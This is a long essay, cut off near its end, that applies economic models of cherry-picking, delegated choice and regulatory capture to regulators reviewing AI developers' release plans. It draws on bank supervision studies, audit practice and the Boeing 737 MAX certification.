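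Suppose first that the regulator can never evaluate a plan. Its decision cannot depend on *x*, so the developer loses nothing by submitting the plan with the largest *x*. With *K* plans to choose from, the largest *x* is on average

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*.

The smallest of the *K* draws averages 1/*K*, the second smallest averages 1/(*K* − 1) more than that, and so on up to the largest.

| Workable plans | Average *x* of the submitted plan | Regulator's average payoff from approving |
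|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 2.08 | −0.08 |
| 8 | 2.72 | −0.72 |

The regulator should approve if the developer has up to three plans and refuse if it has four or more. With four plans, the harm from unsound submissions outweighs the benefit from sound ones, even though the developer submits a sound plan 56 percent of the time. This is true even though the individual plans are no worse than when there are fewer, and the developer almost certainly has at least one sound plan.

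Extra plans would not cause this damage if the regulator could evaluate every submission. The regulator would approve any sound plan, and the developer would submit the sound plan it preferred. More plans would only raise the chance that a sound one exists.

### A regulator who can sometimes check

Most of the paper concerns the case in between, where the regulator can evaluate the submitted plan with probability λ and is otherwise uninformed. The developer knows λ but does not know, when it submits a plan, whether the regulator will be able to evaluate it.

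Take eight plans and λ = 1/4. Let *C* be what the developer's favourite plan is worth to it, and *M* what its favourite sound plan is worth. If these are the same plan, the developer simply submits it. If they differ, it has to choose between them. An informed regulator approves the sound plan and refuses the other, while an uninformed one approves either with some probability α. The developer therefore submits the unsound plan, which Ali and colleagues call cherry-picking, when

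(1 − λ)α*C* > [λ + (1 − λ)α]*M*.

This rearranges to

(*C* − *M*)/*M* > λ/[(1 − λ)α].

The left side is the proportional gain from cherry-picking. The right side is the threshold this gain must exceed, which rises when the regulator is more likely to be informed or less willing to approve what it cannot evaluate.

If the uninformed regulator always approved (α = 1), the developer would cherry-pick whenever its favourite plan was worth at least a third more to it than its best sound one (a bar of 1/3). This happens in about 62 percent of cases. The regulator would then lose on average by approving plans it could not evaluate, so it would want to refuse them.

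But always refusing is not stable either. An unsound plan would never pass, so the developer would submit a sound one whenever it had one. The regulator would then gain by approving.

In the only equilibrium, the uninformed regulator approves sometimes, with α at about 0.17. This raises the bar to about 2, so the developer cherry-picks only if its favourite plan is worth roughly three times as much to it as its best sound one. It does so in 16 percent of cases and otherwise offers a mutually beneficial plan. At this mix, a plan the regulator cannot evaluate is worth exactly zero to it on average, so the regulator is willing to approve some and refuse others.

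Only 34 percent of proposals pass, even though most are sound. The regulator is informed a quarter of the time and then approves 84 percent of the plans it sees, which contributes 21 percentage points. The rest of the time it is uninformed and approves 17 percent, which contributes the other 13.

A plan with an 84 percent chance of being sound is worth nothing on average because the sound plans that developers choose tend to have *x* just below 2, which leaves the regulator a small gain, while the unsound ones tend to have *x* far above 2. As the number of plans grows, this gain shrinks towards zero, and even rare cherry-picking can cancel it. The developer then submits a sound plan nearly every time, but the approval rate falls towards 25 percent because the regulator approves almost nothing it cannot evaluate.

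A developer that cannot predict which official will handle its file, or how cautious that official will be, may face odds similar to a coin toss, even though no agency decides that way. Caution also has a drawback in this model, because a more risk-averse regulator refuses more of the plans it cannot evaluate. The developer has to offer such a regulator a better mix of plans before it will approve any.

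Ali and colleagues illustrate the argument with the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, when critics took the vague wording of one article as a sign that its drafters were hiding their purpose. A case like this is consistent with the model but does not test it, because senators had many other reasons to vote against the treaty.

### When approving unseen plans is rational

The uninformed regulator approves more often as λ rises, until at a critical value λ* it approves everything. Below that value,

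α = [λ/(1 − λ)] / [λ*/(1 − λ*)].

With eight plans and the figures above, λ* is about two thirds. If the regulator is informed at least that often, the developer has so much to lose from cherry-picking that the plans it submits are good enough on average to approve without checking. An official can therefore be acting sensibly in approving a plan they don't understand, as long as the chance that someone can check it is high enough.

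This justification depends on the developer not knowing which submissions will get an expert reading. An AI company may know that an agency employs nobody who can judge a particular kind of claim, such as how reliably the company can monitor its model. λ is zero for that kind of claim, however well the agency handles others. Hiring experts will not raise λ if no method exists for testing the claim.

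The model also leaves out reputation. In the model, a developer whose unsound plan reaches an informed regulator loses only that approval. A real frontier developer would probably lose more if it were found out, and so would cherry-pick less than the model predicts.

Below the critical value of λ, the developer's and the regulator's payoffs both rise in proportion to λ, so both gain when the regulator is better informed. In the eight-plan example, raising λ from 1/4 to 1/2 doubles the developer's payoff from 0.58 to 1.16 and the regulator's from 0.10 to 0.20. The overall approval rate rises from 34 percent to about two thirds.

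Developers in this range submit exactly the same plans as before, so the change does not come from scrutiny making them behave better. The uninformed regulator approves about 51 percent of what it cannot evaluate, up from 17 percent. Even an unsound plan is more likely to pass once submitted, at about 26 percent instead of 13. False approvals therefore rise from about 2 to 4 in every 100 submissions, while approvals of sound plans rise from about 32 to 63. An agency that judged its new experts only by the number of false approvals would conclude that they had made things worse.

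Above the critical value, more expertise does discipline developers, and it lowers their payoff because they lose approvals of unsound plans without gaining any of sound ones. Ali and colleagues see the results below that value as a reason why industry groups and activists spend so much effort educating regulators. But the model assumes that an informed regulator sees the true payoffs. It does not cover officials who learn about AI safety mainly from the companies they oversee, and who may pick up the companies' opinions along with the facts.

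In an extension, the developer first has to spend effort to find any workable plan. The developer works hardest when λ is at the critical value, because below that point a better-informed regulator approves more of the plans the developer finds. An agency with few experts may therefore gain more by concentrating them on one developer. Suppose two identical developers submit plans and the agency can be informed either half the time about one (λ = 1/2) or a quarter of the time about each (λ = 1/4). If the cost of effort rises with its square, the developer's effort and the regulator's gain from each plan are both proportional to λ, so the regulator's expected gain from each developer is proportional to λ². Concentrating on one developer gives 1/4 on this scale, and splitting gives 2 × 1/16 = 1/8. But the neglected developer would have almost no chance of approval, and a public agency could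 hardly defend treating two identical companies that way.

### Giving up the choice

A developer would do much better if it could commit to submitting only sound plans. The regulator would approve them all, and in the eight-plan example the payoffs would be 1.47 for the developer and 0.53 for the regulator. But a regulator who cannot evaluate a plan also cannot tell whether the developer has kept its promise, so someone else would have to enforce it.

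The regulator could instead commit to refusing every plan it could not evaluate. The developer would then always submit a sound plan, but it would pass only in the quarter of cases when the regulator could evaluate it. The regulator's payoff would rise from 0.10 to 0.13, and the developer's would fall from 0.58 to 0.37.

Ali and colleagues also consider picking one of the eight plans at random instead of letting the developer choose. A random plan is worth 1 to the regulator on average, so the regulator approves it even when uninformed. When informed, it blocks the 14 percent of plans that are unsound, which brings the payoffs to 0.90 for the developer and 1.03 for the regulator. The developer's payoff is about 55 percent higher than when it chooses the plan itself.

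| Arrangement (eight plans, λ = 1/4) | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses freely | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Regulator commits to refuse what it cannot evaluate | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Developer commits to submit only sound plans | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| Random selection | 0.90 | 1.03 |

Random selection is hard because only the developer knows all the workable plans. A company asked to list eight plans could list its favourite and seven close copies. A standard release plan, written by an outside body before the model exists, might come closer to random selection by removing the developer's choice, though it would fit each model less well than a plan made for it.

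A developer who finds plans faster can leave both itself and the regulator worse off. In another version of the model, plans arrive over time and the developer decides when to stop looking. With λ = 1/4 and a discount rate of 1, doubling the arrival rate from three plans per unit of time to six lowers the developer's payoff by 44 percent and the regulator's by 35 percent. When new plans arrive quickly, the developer loses little by waiting for a more lucrative one. The regulator anticipates this and starts refusing some of the plans it cannot evaluate.

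### Menus of plans

Regulators could ask for several plans and choose among them. Courts and civil services already fill some posts this way, with one body nominating several candidates and another appointing one of them.

Suppose the regulator can never evaluate a plan and the developer has to submit two. The developer submits its two favourites, and the regulator, if it approves, picks one at random. The average *x* of the chosen plan is half a point lower than with a single submission, because the second-largest draw is on average 1 below the largest. That reduction is enough for the regulator to approve when there are up to six workable plans, compared with three under a single submission.

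The remedy can backfire when the regulator is sometimes informed. With λ = 1/4 and a menu of two plans, the uninformed regulator always approves when there are six or fewer workable plans. When there are eight or more, it always refuses, so the overall approval rate drops to about a quarter, compared with a third for single submissions.

A developer submitting a single plan has to choose between pleasing the informed regulator and exploiting the uninformed one. With a short menu it can do both, by including one sound plan and filling the other places with plans that mainly benefit itself. The informed regulator can choose the sound plan. An uninformed regulator picking blindly would probably get one of the self-serving plans, so it refuses the whole menu. In the example, the regulator is better off with the two-plan menu whenever the developer has between two and ten plans, while the developer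 gains from it only when it has between four and seven.

The uninformed regulator can trust the menu only if it includes a large enough share of the workable plans. When there are many plans, the cutoff in this example is 1/e, or about 37 percent. If the developer submits its favourite fraction *b* of all plans, these are the ones with *x* above some value *q*, where e^(−*q*) = *b*. Because *x* is exponentially distributed, its average over these plans is *q* + 1. The regulator breaks even when this average equals 2, so *q* = 1 and *b* = 1/e.

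A regulator that asked an AI company for three alternative release plans would not know whether those were most of the workable plans or a tiny fraction of them. It would also need to ensure the plans were real alternatives, because the calculation assumes independent draws. Three plans that differ only in the length of a monitoring period would give it little protection.

### Rules for a regulator who can check

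Even if the regulator can evaluate every plan it receives, the developer may be holding back a better one. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) studies a decision-maker in this position, who can verify the characteristics of the proposed project but does not know which other projects were available.

The working paper of the same title, Armstrong and Vickers (2008), starts with merger control. Suppose a firm can choose between two mergers. The first raises profits by 10 and costs consumers 4, for a total gain of 6. The second raises profits by 5 and benefits consumers by 4, for a total gain of 9. If the authority approves any merger with a positive total, the firm proposes the first. If it approves only mergers that do not hurt consumers, the firm has to propose the second, and total welfare is higher even though the authority ignores profits.

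Under the stricter rule, the authority blocks the first merger even when it is the only one available, and so gives up a gain of 6. With these numbers, the stricter rule is better if the firm has both options more than two thirds of the time.

Armstrong and Vickers derive the best fixed rule for the general case. Let *u* be a project's value to the firm and *v* its separate value to the authority, which may also give some weight to *u*. The authority should approve a project if *v* is at least some threshold *r*(*u*), and the threshold should exclude some projects that the authority would like. The authority loses almost nothing by excluding a barely worthwhile project, and doing so sometimes leads the firm to propose an alternative that is much better for the authority. The rule should depart furthest from the authority's true preferences when a project is very valuable to the firm, since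 such projects are the most likely to displace something better. Under mild conditions, the authority should also approve a smaller share of projects when the firm has more of them to choose from.

In the eight-plan example, a regulator that can always check plans and approves every sound one gets 0.53 on average, because the developer picks plans with *x* close to 2. If the regulator instead announces in advance that it will approve only plans with *x* of 0.4 or less, its payoff rises to about 1.66, while the developer's falls from 1.47 to about 0.26. The developer has such a plan about 96 percent of the time. If the developer had only one plan, the same rule would give the regulator 0.60, compared with 1.14 from approving any sound plan. A regulator that overestimates how many plans a developer has can therefore do a lot of harm by being strict.

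The regulator has to stick to its rule, even though it would gain 1 by approving a plan with *x* = 1. A developer who expects it to give in will not look for anything better. Mallick and Teoman (2025), in *The Art of Waiting*, point out that an antitrust authority may be unable to commit like this when firms can propose projects over several rounds. If no acceptable proposal arrives, the authority may infer that none is feasible, which weakens its reason for holding out. AI developers can also revise and resubmit, so their regulator would face the same difficulty. *Iterated Revelation* (2023) describes a scheme for merger control in which the authority does not have to commit in advance to which mergers it would approve, or even describe them. But the paper's basic model assumes that both sides know what a project is worth once the firm has revealed it.

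**Approving some plans by lottery.** The best rule of the Armstrong and Vickers kind depends on how many projects the firm is likely to have and how good they are, which a regulator may not know for a new technology. In *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, Guo and Shmaya (2023) look for a rule that does tolerably well in every case. Like the regulator in Malladi's model, their decision-maker minimises the largest regret it could face. Its regret is the value it would get from the best available project minus the value it gets.

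Suppose a plan is worth between 0 and 1 to the regulator and between *u*₀ and 1 to the developer. Consider a plan worth 1 to the developer and *v* to the regulator. If the regulator approves it with probability above *u*₀, a developer who also has a plan worth *u*₀ to itself and 1 to the regulator will hide the second plan, and the regret is at least 1 − *v*. If the regulator approves it with probability *u*₀ or less, the regret is at least (1 − *u*₀)*v* when it is the only plan available. These two bounds are equal at *v* = 1/(2 − *u*₀), so no rule can guarantee a regret below (1 − *u*₀)/(2 − *u*₀).

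With *u*₀ = 0.5, the lowest regret the regulator can guarantee is 1/3. To achieve this, it approves every plan worth at least 2/3 to it. It approves a lower-tier plan, meaning one worth less than 2/3 to it, with probability 0.5/*u*, where *u* is the plan's value to the developer. A lower-tier plan worth 1 to the developer therefore passes half the time, and one worth 0.8 passes 62.5 percent of the time. The developer expects 0.5 from any lower-tier plan, so it never prefers one to a plan that is certain to pass. Without lotteries, the regulator could not guarantee a regret below 1/2.

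This regulator randomises for a different reason from the uninformed regulator in the cherry-picking model. It knows what the lower-tier plan is worth and sometimes refuses it to discourage developers from hiding a better one. Each refusal gives up a known benefit, so the rule again works only if the regulator is committed to it. A public agency would also have trouble justifying in court its random refusal of a beneficial product.

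Asking for more than one plan reduces the worst regret further, from 1/3 to about 0.17 in this example, and two plans are enough. The regulator uses the second plan as a fallback that is better than refusal. In the cherry-picking model, asking for two plans can lower the approval rate only because the regulator may be unable to evaluate either.

Developers may also choose which tests to offer. Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, mention firms that propose experimental tests to regulators as one application of a related model. A firm can hide tests it could run, but once it discloses one, the regulator knows exactly what that test could reveal. If more capable firms can run every test that less capable ones can, the best rule has the regulator act in some ranges as if it knew every available test, and in others give firms no additional reward for offering better ones. The regulator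 also does better when it has more fallback options of its own.

### When nobody can verify the claims

All of these rules require the regulator to know what a submitted plan is worth. Armstrong and Vickers assume that the authority can verify both *u* and *v* once the firm has proposed a plan, and Guo and Shmaya assume the same. This assumption fails when an AI developer's claims are unverifiable. If the regulator announces that it will approve plans worth at least 2/3, a developer with a plan worth 0.3 can describe it as worth 0.7. Every developer then claims to meet the threshold, and the regulator cannot tell which plans do, so committing to the threshold achieves nothing.

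Armstrong and Vickers note that the assumption allows a project's outcome to be uncertain, as long as both sides have the same information about it when they choose. A threshold rule can therefore work even if nobody knows how often a safeguard will fail, provided that the regulator has all the developer's evidence and can form the same estimate from it. The rule stops working when the developer can withhold information that would change the regulator's estimate.

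Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) review later work on these problems in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*. One of their motivating cases is a regulator who can only accept or reject private proposals. They concede that verification is often impractical when the parties deal with each other only once or when checking is expensive, as with government policy. In one standard setting with verification, a simple threshold rule gives the decision-maker, on average, at least half of what a fully informed one would get. They also describe a 2024 paper, *Simple Delegated Choice*, on rules that ignore the reported values. The decision-maker permits some actions and forbids others in advance, using only general knowledge of how good each tends to be. Such a rule cannot guarantee any fixed share of the fully informed result.

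An AI regulator could apply a rule of this kind to features of a plan that it can observe. For example, it can see whether a developer intends to publish a model's weights or keep the model on its own servers, even if it cannot judge the safety claims for either plan. Forbidding one category would help most if plans in that category were usually worse, but it can help even if they are not, because the developer then has fewer plans to choose from. In the example with no checking, a regulator facing a developer with eight plans would lose 0.72 on average by approving. If a rule left the developer with three plans that were no better on average than the rest, the regulator would gain 0.17 by approving. The gain would disappear if the developer could easily produce new variants within the permitted category.

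## Why reviewers approve what they do not understand

The regulators in the models so far want the best result for the public and reason openly about their own ignorance. In practice, the official who reviews a submission also has a career to think about, and may find it safer to approve an unsound submission than to admit to not following the argument, because the approval may not cause visible trouble for years.

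*Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) models this problem in bank supervision. The title phrase comes from the economist Martin Hellwig. Before the 2008 financial crisis, international rules let banks use their own risk models to work out how much capital they needed, and some banks' capital fell to as little as 2 percent of their unweighted assets. Hellwig attributed this to supervisors being so impressed by the models that they lost sight of the banks' interests. Hakenes and Schnabel suggest that supervisors may instead have seen the conflict of interest clearly but kept quiet about not understanding the models.

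### Searching for a convincing argument

In the model, a bank tries to persuade a supervisor not to tighten regulation, so leaving the bank alone counts as approval. In the paper's numerical example, half of all banks are good and half are weak. A good bank avoids a crisis with probability 80 percent and a weak one with probability 20 percent. A crisis costs society 10 if regulation was loose, while tight regulation always costs 4.4. Leaving a good bank alone therefore saves 2.4 on average, and leaving a weak one alone loses 3.6. The supervisor will approve only if it believes the bank is good with probability at least 3.6/(2.4 + 3.6), or 60 percent. Since only half the banks are good, it will tighten regulation unless the bank persuades it not to.

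The bank looks for an argument, such as a study or a stress test, by drawing balls from an urn. A green ball is an argument against regulation and a red one is an argument for it. Green balls make up 80 percent of a good bank's urn and 20 percent of a weak bank's. Each draw costs the bank an amount *c*, which varies between cases and averages 1, and escaping regulation is worth 20 to the bank. The bank can throw back any red ball and draw again, and the supervisor sees only the ball the bank chooses to show.

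Any bank that keeps drawing will eventually find a green ball, so the supervisor learns something only because weak banks pay for more draws and are more likely to give up. Each ball has a complexity between 0 and 1 that everyone can see, and the bank in the example can use balls with complexity up to 0.7. If the supervisor accepts only balls within a complexity band of width *w*, a good bank draws an acceptable green ball with probability 0.8*w*. It searches if the expected cost, *c*/(0.8*w*), is below 20, so *c* must be less than 16*w*. A weak bank searches only if *c* < 4*w*.

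If the supervisor accepted any green ball (*w* = 0.7), almost all good banks would produce one, but so would 94 percent of weak banks. A bank with an argument would then have just under a 52 percent chance of being good. Narrowing the band to *w* = 0.268 raises that chance to 60 percent, because 98.6 percent of good banks still search but only 65.8 percent of weak ones do. In equilibrium, the supervisor therefore rejects arguments with a complexity below 0.432.

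A supervisor with a threshold below 50 percent would leave every bank alone without hearing an argument. One with a threshold above 80 percent would regulate every bank, since no argument in this model can raise the probability that a bank is good above 80 percent. If the threshold falls in a narrow range just above 50 percent, the supervisor accepts arguments of any complexity, but only some of the time.

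The supervisor is more demanding when arguments are easy to find or escaping regulation is worth more. If escape were worth 40 instead of 20, the acceptable band would be half as wide. Both conditions are likely to apply to AI developers, because they can use their own models to search for favourable analyses and a release can be worth a great deal. A supervisor that starts with a higher opinion of banks is less demanding.

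### When a reviewer bluffs

Hakenes and Schnabel then suppose that half of supervisors understand every argument, while the other half understand only those with a complexity up to 0.5. If less expert supervisors do not mind admitting this limit, they tell the bank and accept arguments with a complexity between 0.232 and 0.5 instead of between 0.432 and 0.7. The band is equally wide, so the same banks search and the decisions are just as good.

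When supervisors care about looking expert, the less expert ones approve arguments they don't understand. An expert who sees a complex argument either accepts it or explains what is wrong with it, so a supervisor who regulates the bank without explaining the flaw reveals a lack of expertise. The bank doesn't know whether its supervisor is an expert, so when it draws a red ball with a complexity above 0.5, it may show the ball and hope the supervisor bluffs. Weak banks do this far more often, partly because they draw more red balls and partly because finding a green one would cost them more.

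Experts easily spot these red balls. Because many weak banks give up searching for a green ball, experts can relax their standard slightly, from a minimum complexity of 0.432 to 0.327. Applying the paper's formulas to its example gives these approval rates.

| Supervisor | Good banks approved | Weak banks approved | Share of approved banks that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any supervisor, when none of them bluffs | 99% | 66% | 60% |
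| Expert, when less expert colleagues bluff | 99% | 66% | 60% |
| Less expert supervisor who bluffs | almost 100% | 95% | 51% |

A supervisor who bluffs approves about 98 banks in 100 and does little better than one who approves them all. Compared with regulating every bank, society loses about 52 per hundred banks, as much as it would lose from five crises. Even an expert does no better than regulating every bank, because experts relax their standard until the approved banks just meet the threshold. Hakenes and Schnabel point out that a supervisor might do best to commit to not hearing the bank's arguments.

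Bluffing is rational for a supervisor if a reputation for expertise is valuable enough. In the example, outsiders initially give each supervisor a 50 percent chance of being an expert. If a supervisor approves a complex argument, that estimate falls to about 48 percent if the bank stays healthy and about 43 percent if it fails. If the supervisor regulates the bank without being able to refute the argument, the estimate falls to zero. A failure does little damage to a supervisor's reputation because experts also approve many banks that later fail.

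The problem gets worse as banks become more sophisticated. Once the bank can use arguments of complexity up to 0.94, the less expert supervisor understands none of the arguments that experts accept.

Hakenes and Schnabel suggest simpler rules, higher pay to attract better supervisors, and protection from career pressure. The case for simpler rules is stronger than their example suggests, because experts don't need to prefer complex arguments. If all supervisors accepted only arguments with a complexity below 0.268, the band would be as wide as before, and the less expert supervisors would understand everything in it. Those supervisors would then approve 66 percent of weak banks instead of 95 percent. But simple rules can be crude in practice. For example, a minimum ratio of capital to total assets doesn't account for how risky the assets are, so Hakenes and Schnabel propose it as a backstop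 if the other remedies aren't feasible.

Supervisors in the model can't ask a colleague for help or send an argument back for a clearer explanation. The model also assumes that experts understand everything, but nobody has a reliable test for some AI claims, and an expert can admit that without looking incompetent. Bluffing seems a bigger danger when a few specialists can evaluate a claim but the official in charge cannot.

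### Other pressures on reviewers

Reviewers also have to think about which of their mistakes other people will notice. A company knows immediately when officials refuse its product and has good reason to complain, as Anthropic did publicly after the Fable 5 order. People harmed by a mistaken approval may not learn the cause for years. In *Squawk and Capture*, Leaver (2001) models a regulator on a short contract who wants to impress future employers. The firm reveals how good or bad the regulator's unfavourable decisions were, so the regulator makes favourable ones more often to keep it quiet. Leaver finds that explicit incentive schemes and changes in the pool of regulators may limit the problem.

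The pressure reverses after a visible disaster. If a product kills people suddenly and in public, everyone can see that approving it was a mistake, but the benefits lost by refusing other products remain hard to see. Reviewers may then refuse sound submissions to protect themselves.

Regulators also depend on the industry for information. The law professor James Kwak told ProMarket that Gary Gensler, when he ran the US derivatives regulator, said 95 percent of his meetings were with banks and industry associations. Kwak thinks regulators before the financial crisis were often sincere, but that officials are more likely to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. He calls this cultural capture. He expects it to matter most when an industry is highly technical and people see it as the future, and he thinks technology fits that description. AI developers certainly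 fit it. But Kwak concedes that it is hard to tell in any single case whether officials deferred to an industry or agreed with it. New Financial's *Thinking allowed* summarises a paper by the economist Luigi Zingales that also finds that well-intentioned regulators can end up serving outside interests, for reasons including career concerns and reliance on information.

A reviewer who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to avoid upsetting it. But developers also hire people who can find flaws in a safety argument, and a reviewer can show that skill by being strict. The prospect of a job could therefore make reviewers more or less likely to approve a submission, and evidence is needed to tell which.

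### Evidence from bank supervision

Strict and lenient regulators are usually hard to compare because companies can choose where to operate, so a regulator with many failures may have attracted worse companies. Since the mid-1990s, however, federal and state examiners have taken turns inspecting many state-chartered American banks every 12 or 18 months on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to avoid the problem, by comparing how the two kinds of examiner rated the same bank.

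Federal and state examiners both rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). In a sample covering 1996 to 2010, federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and 45 percent of the upgrades, according to a working paper by Agarwal and colleagues (2013). They also made 69 percent of the more serious downgrades, to a rating of 3 or worse. The gap between federal and state ratings was largest for management quality, which leaves examiners the most room for judgement. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

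The leniency of state examiners probably did harm. Banks that federal examiners had rated more harshly than state examiners did were more likely to end up in severe distress. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between the two ratings raised the likelihood by 40 percent. This result held after the researchers controlled for general disagreement between examiners. When federal and state examiners went from both examining a bank every year to taking turns, the bank's ratings became more lenient than those of similar banks outside the scheme.

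Agarwal and colleagues show convincingly that the two examiners judged the same banks differently, but they are careful not to claim that the rotation proves leniency caused the later distress. The best number of failing banks is also above zero, because some risk-taking is useful. The sample includes only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination, and most were small.

The state examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high, which suggests they worried about the local economy. Shortages of money and skilled staff also played a part, which is consistent with some examiners approving what they cannot assess, though the study can't show that anyone bluffed. It found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient because they hoped to work for banks, although Agarwal and colleagues had listed capture by the industry among the explanations in a 2012 version. State regulators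 objected to some of the data and complained that two of the four authors worked in the Federal Reserve system, according to a press article on Sumit Agarwal's website.

In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York hired David Beim, a former Columbia Business School professor, to examine how it supervised banks. Beim called the New York Fed "surprisingly bland in enforcing its rules against big banks", as Central Banking reported, and found that it discouraged independent thinking. ProMarket quotes his finding that a number of people believed supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference" and had looked for problems less aggressively as a result. These are opinions, and Beim had no comparison group like the one in the rotation study, but they describe how colleagues treat an examiner who raises an objection, which ratings cannot show.

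Later evidence on the largest banks is more encouraging. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve began running annual stress tests that estimate how much banks would lose in a severe downturn. *Bank Stress Testing* (Schneider, Strahan and Yang, 2023) found that the Fed treated the largest trading banks more strictly than other banks, although they have the most to gain from influencing the tests. The Fed's model predicted larger losses for these banks than their own models did, and this gap was almost 1.5 percentage points of risk-weighted assets wider than at other banks. The trading banks also failed more often, even when the study controlled for their numerical results.

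Schneider and colleagues conclude that the tests served the public interest by forcing large trading banks to hold more capital. But they show only that the Fed was tougher on these banks than on others, not that it was tough enough on any of them. They detected no effect of lobbying or connections with regulators on the numerical part of the tests. They found some evidence that banks with connections were less likely to fail the qualitative part, but they hesitate to make much of it because the effects were generally weak elsewhere.

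The Fed's own model probably helps explain the difference from the years before the crisis, because examiners who can calculate a bank's losses themselves don't have to pretend to follow the bank's calculation. Schneider and colleagues warn that recent changes, which relaxed limits on payouts to shareholders and reduced the information published about the tests, may make capture easier.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

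Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS reacted to a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017. Several official bodies investigated how this had happened, including a committee of the US House of Representatives, the Transportation Department's inspector general, the National Transportation Safety Board and an international panel of aviation authorities.

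Boeing had presented MCAS as a modest addition to an existing system and said MCAS would rarely operate in normal flight. The company assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction as a familiar emergency and correct it within seconds. It also argued that pilots of earlier 737s did not need simulator training for the new model. According to the House committee, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training.

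Much of the review took place inside Boeing. American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf. The inspector general found that the FAA had eventually delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans.

During flight testing in 2016, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful and extended it to lower speeds. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told the inspector general they had not. The international panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plans independently. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested how pilots responded when MCAS moved the aircraft's tail, but without the alarms that a failed sensor would also trigger. In one of Boeing's simulator tests,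 a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, a delay Boeing judged would be catastrophic. The House committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA about this result.

In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that employees had deceived the FAA officials who set training requirements. A jury later acquitted the only former employee charged over the deception.

The MCAS failure differs from Hakenes and Schnabel's model because several key reviewers had never seen the information that should have worried them, so they had no need to bluff. Other events during the certification look more like pressure to approve. The House committee described FAA managers overruling their own specialists, who wanted better protection for the aircraft's rudder cables.

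The FAA's behaviour after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes shows how visible harm changes a regulator's choices. In December 2018, after the first crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer more than 15 further fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the fleet three days after the second crash, by which time China and the European Union had already done so, and kept it on the ground for 20 months. Part of this change came from new evidence, since a second similar crash strongly suggested a design fault, but the FAA had already had the estimate of further crashes for three months.

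### What a high approval rate can mean

More than 99 percent of American public companies receive a clean audit opinion on their accounts, according to figures cited in *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (Matsuno, 2025). This could mean that auditors approve almost anything, especially since companies choose and pay them. Matsuno suggests another reason, that auditors guide their clients towards acceptable accounts before deciding.

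In his main example, a company's manager has to report the value of an asset that is hard to price. The auditor works out the correct value, but the manager knows only that it is between 1 and 9, with every value equally likely. The manager wants to report the highest number that the auditor will accept. The auditor loses the square of the error by accepting a report and loses 1 by rejecting it, so the auditor accepts any report within 1 of the correct value.

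If the auditor says nothing, the manager gambles by reporting 8, and the auditor accepts this only a quarter of the time. If the auditor reveals the correct value, the manager reports 1 more, because he knows the auditor will still accept it. Matsuno's solution is for the auditor to be truthful but vague. For example, saying only that the value is between 5 and 9 gives the manager some guidance without revealing exactly how high a report the auditor will accept.

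| What the auditor tells the manager | Reports accepted | Auditor's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0.83 |
| Whether the value is in 1–2, 2–5 or 5–9 | 62.5% | 0.58 |
| Which of five equal ranges contains the value | 100% | 0.25 |
| The exact value | 100% | 1.00 |

The auditor approves every report in the last two rows, so someone who saw only the approval rate could not tell the two cases apart. With five ranges, the average report is 0.2 too high. With exact disclosure, every report is 1 too high, and the auditor does worse than by staying silent.

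Matsuno's result depends on the auditor knowing the right answer, so it can't justify high approval rates by an uninformed regulator. The result is also hard to test because auditors' conversations with clients are confidential. In the model, a more independent auditor, who loses less by rejecting a report, sometimes gives the client less guidance.

Another innocent explanation comes from the FDA's drug pipeline, where companies drop most candidates before applying. To distinguish these explanations from poor screening, an agency would need to keep early drafts and withdrawn submissions as well as its final decisions. Those records would show whether developers had fixed or abandoned unsound plans before the decision. If reviewers guide developers well, the final versions should contain fewer serious errors than the first drafts, and the corrections should follow from reviewers' questions.

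An agency could also assign reviewers at random, or rotate them as the bank supervisors do, and compare their approval rates. In Hakenes and Schnabel's example, experts approve 83 percent of banks and bluffers approve 98 percent of the same pool. Approval rates could also differ because some reviewers worry more about the local economy or about delay. Bluffing would be the more likely explanation if the gap were widest for the most complex submissions.

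Later events can also show that a reviewer missed something. If a company has to correct its accounts after an auditor approved them, that suggests the auditor missed an error. An AI incident that contradicts a developer's claim would likewise suggest that the regulator who accepted the claim missed a problem. But severe AI failures may be too rare to reveal much within a few years. A quicker method is to plant known errors in copies of real submissions and count how many the reviewers find, although this only tests whether they can find the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

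These records would be especially useful for frontier AI, where a regulator makes only twenty or so decisions a year. A regulator with a 10 percent chance of refusing each submission will still approve all of them in about one year out of eight.

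## Tests that developers with unsafe systems would not pay to take

A regulator who cannot follow a developer's argument may still be able to use what the developer knows about its system's safety. If approval depends on an expensive test, a developer who knows that its system is unsafe will expect to fail and may decide not to pay for it. The test then deters an unsound submission without being run.

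### When an attempt costs more than it brings in

Suppose a test costs *c*, approval is worth *R* to the developer, and an unsafe system passes by luck with probability α. An attempt brings in α*R* on average, so a developer with an unsafe system loses money by trying whenever

α*R* < *c*.

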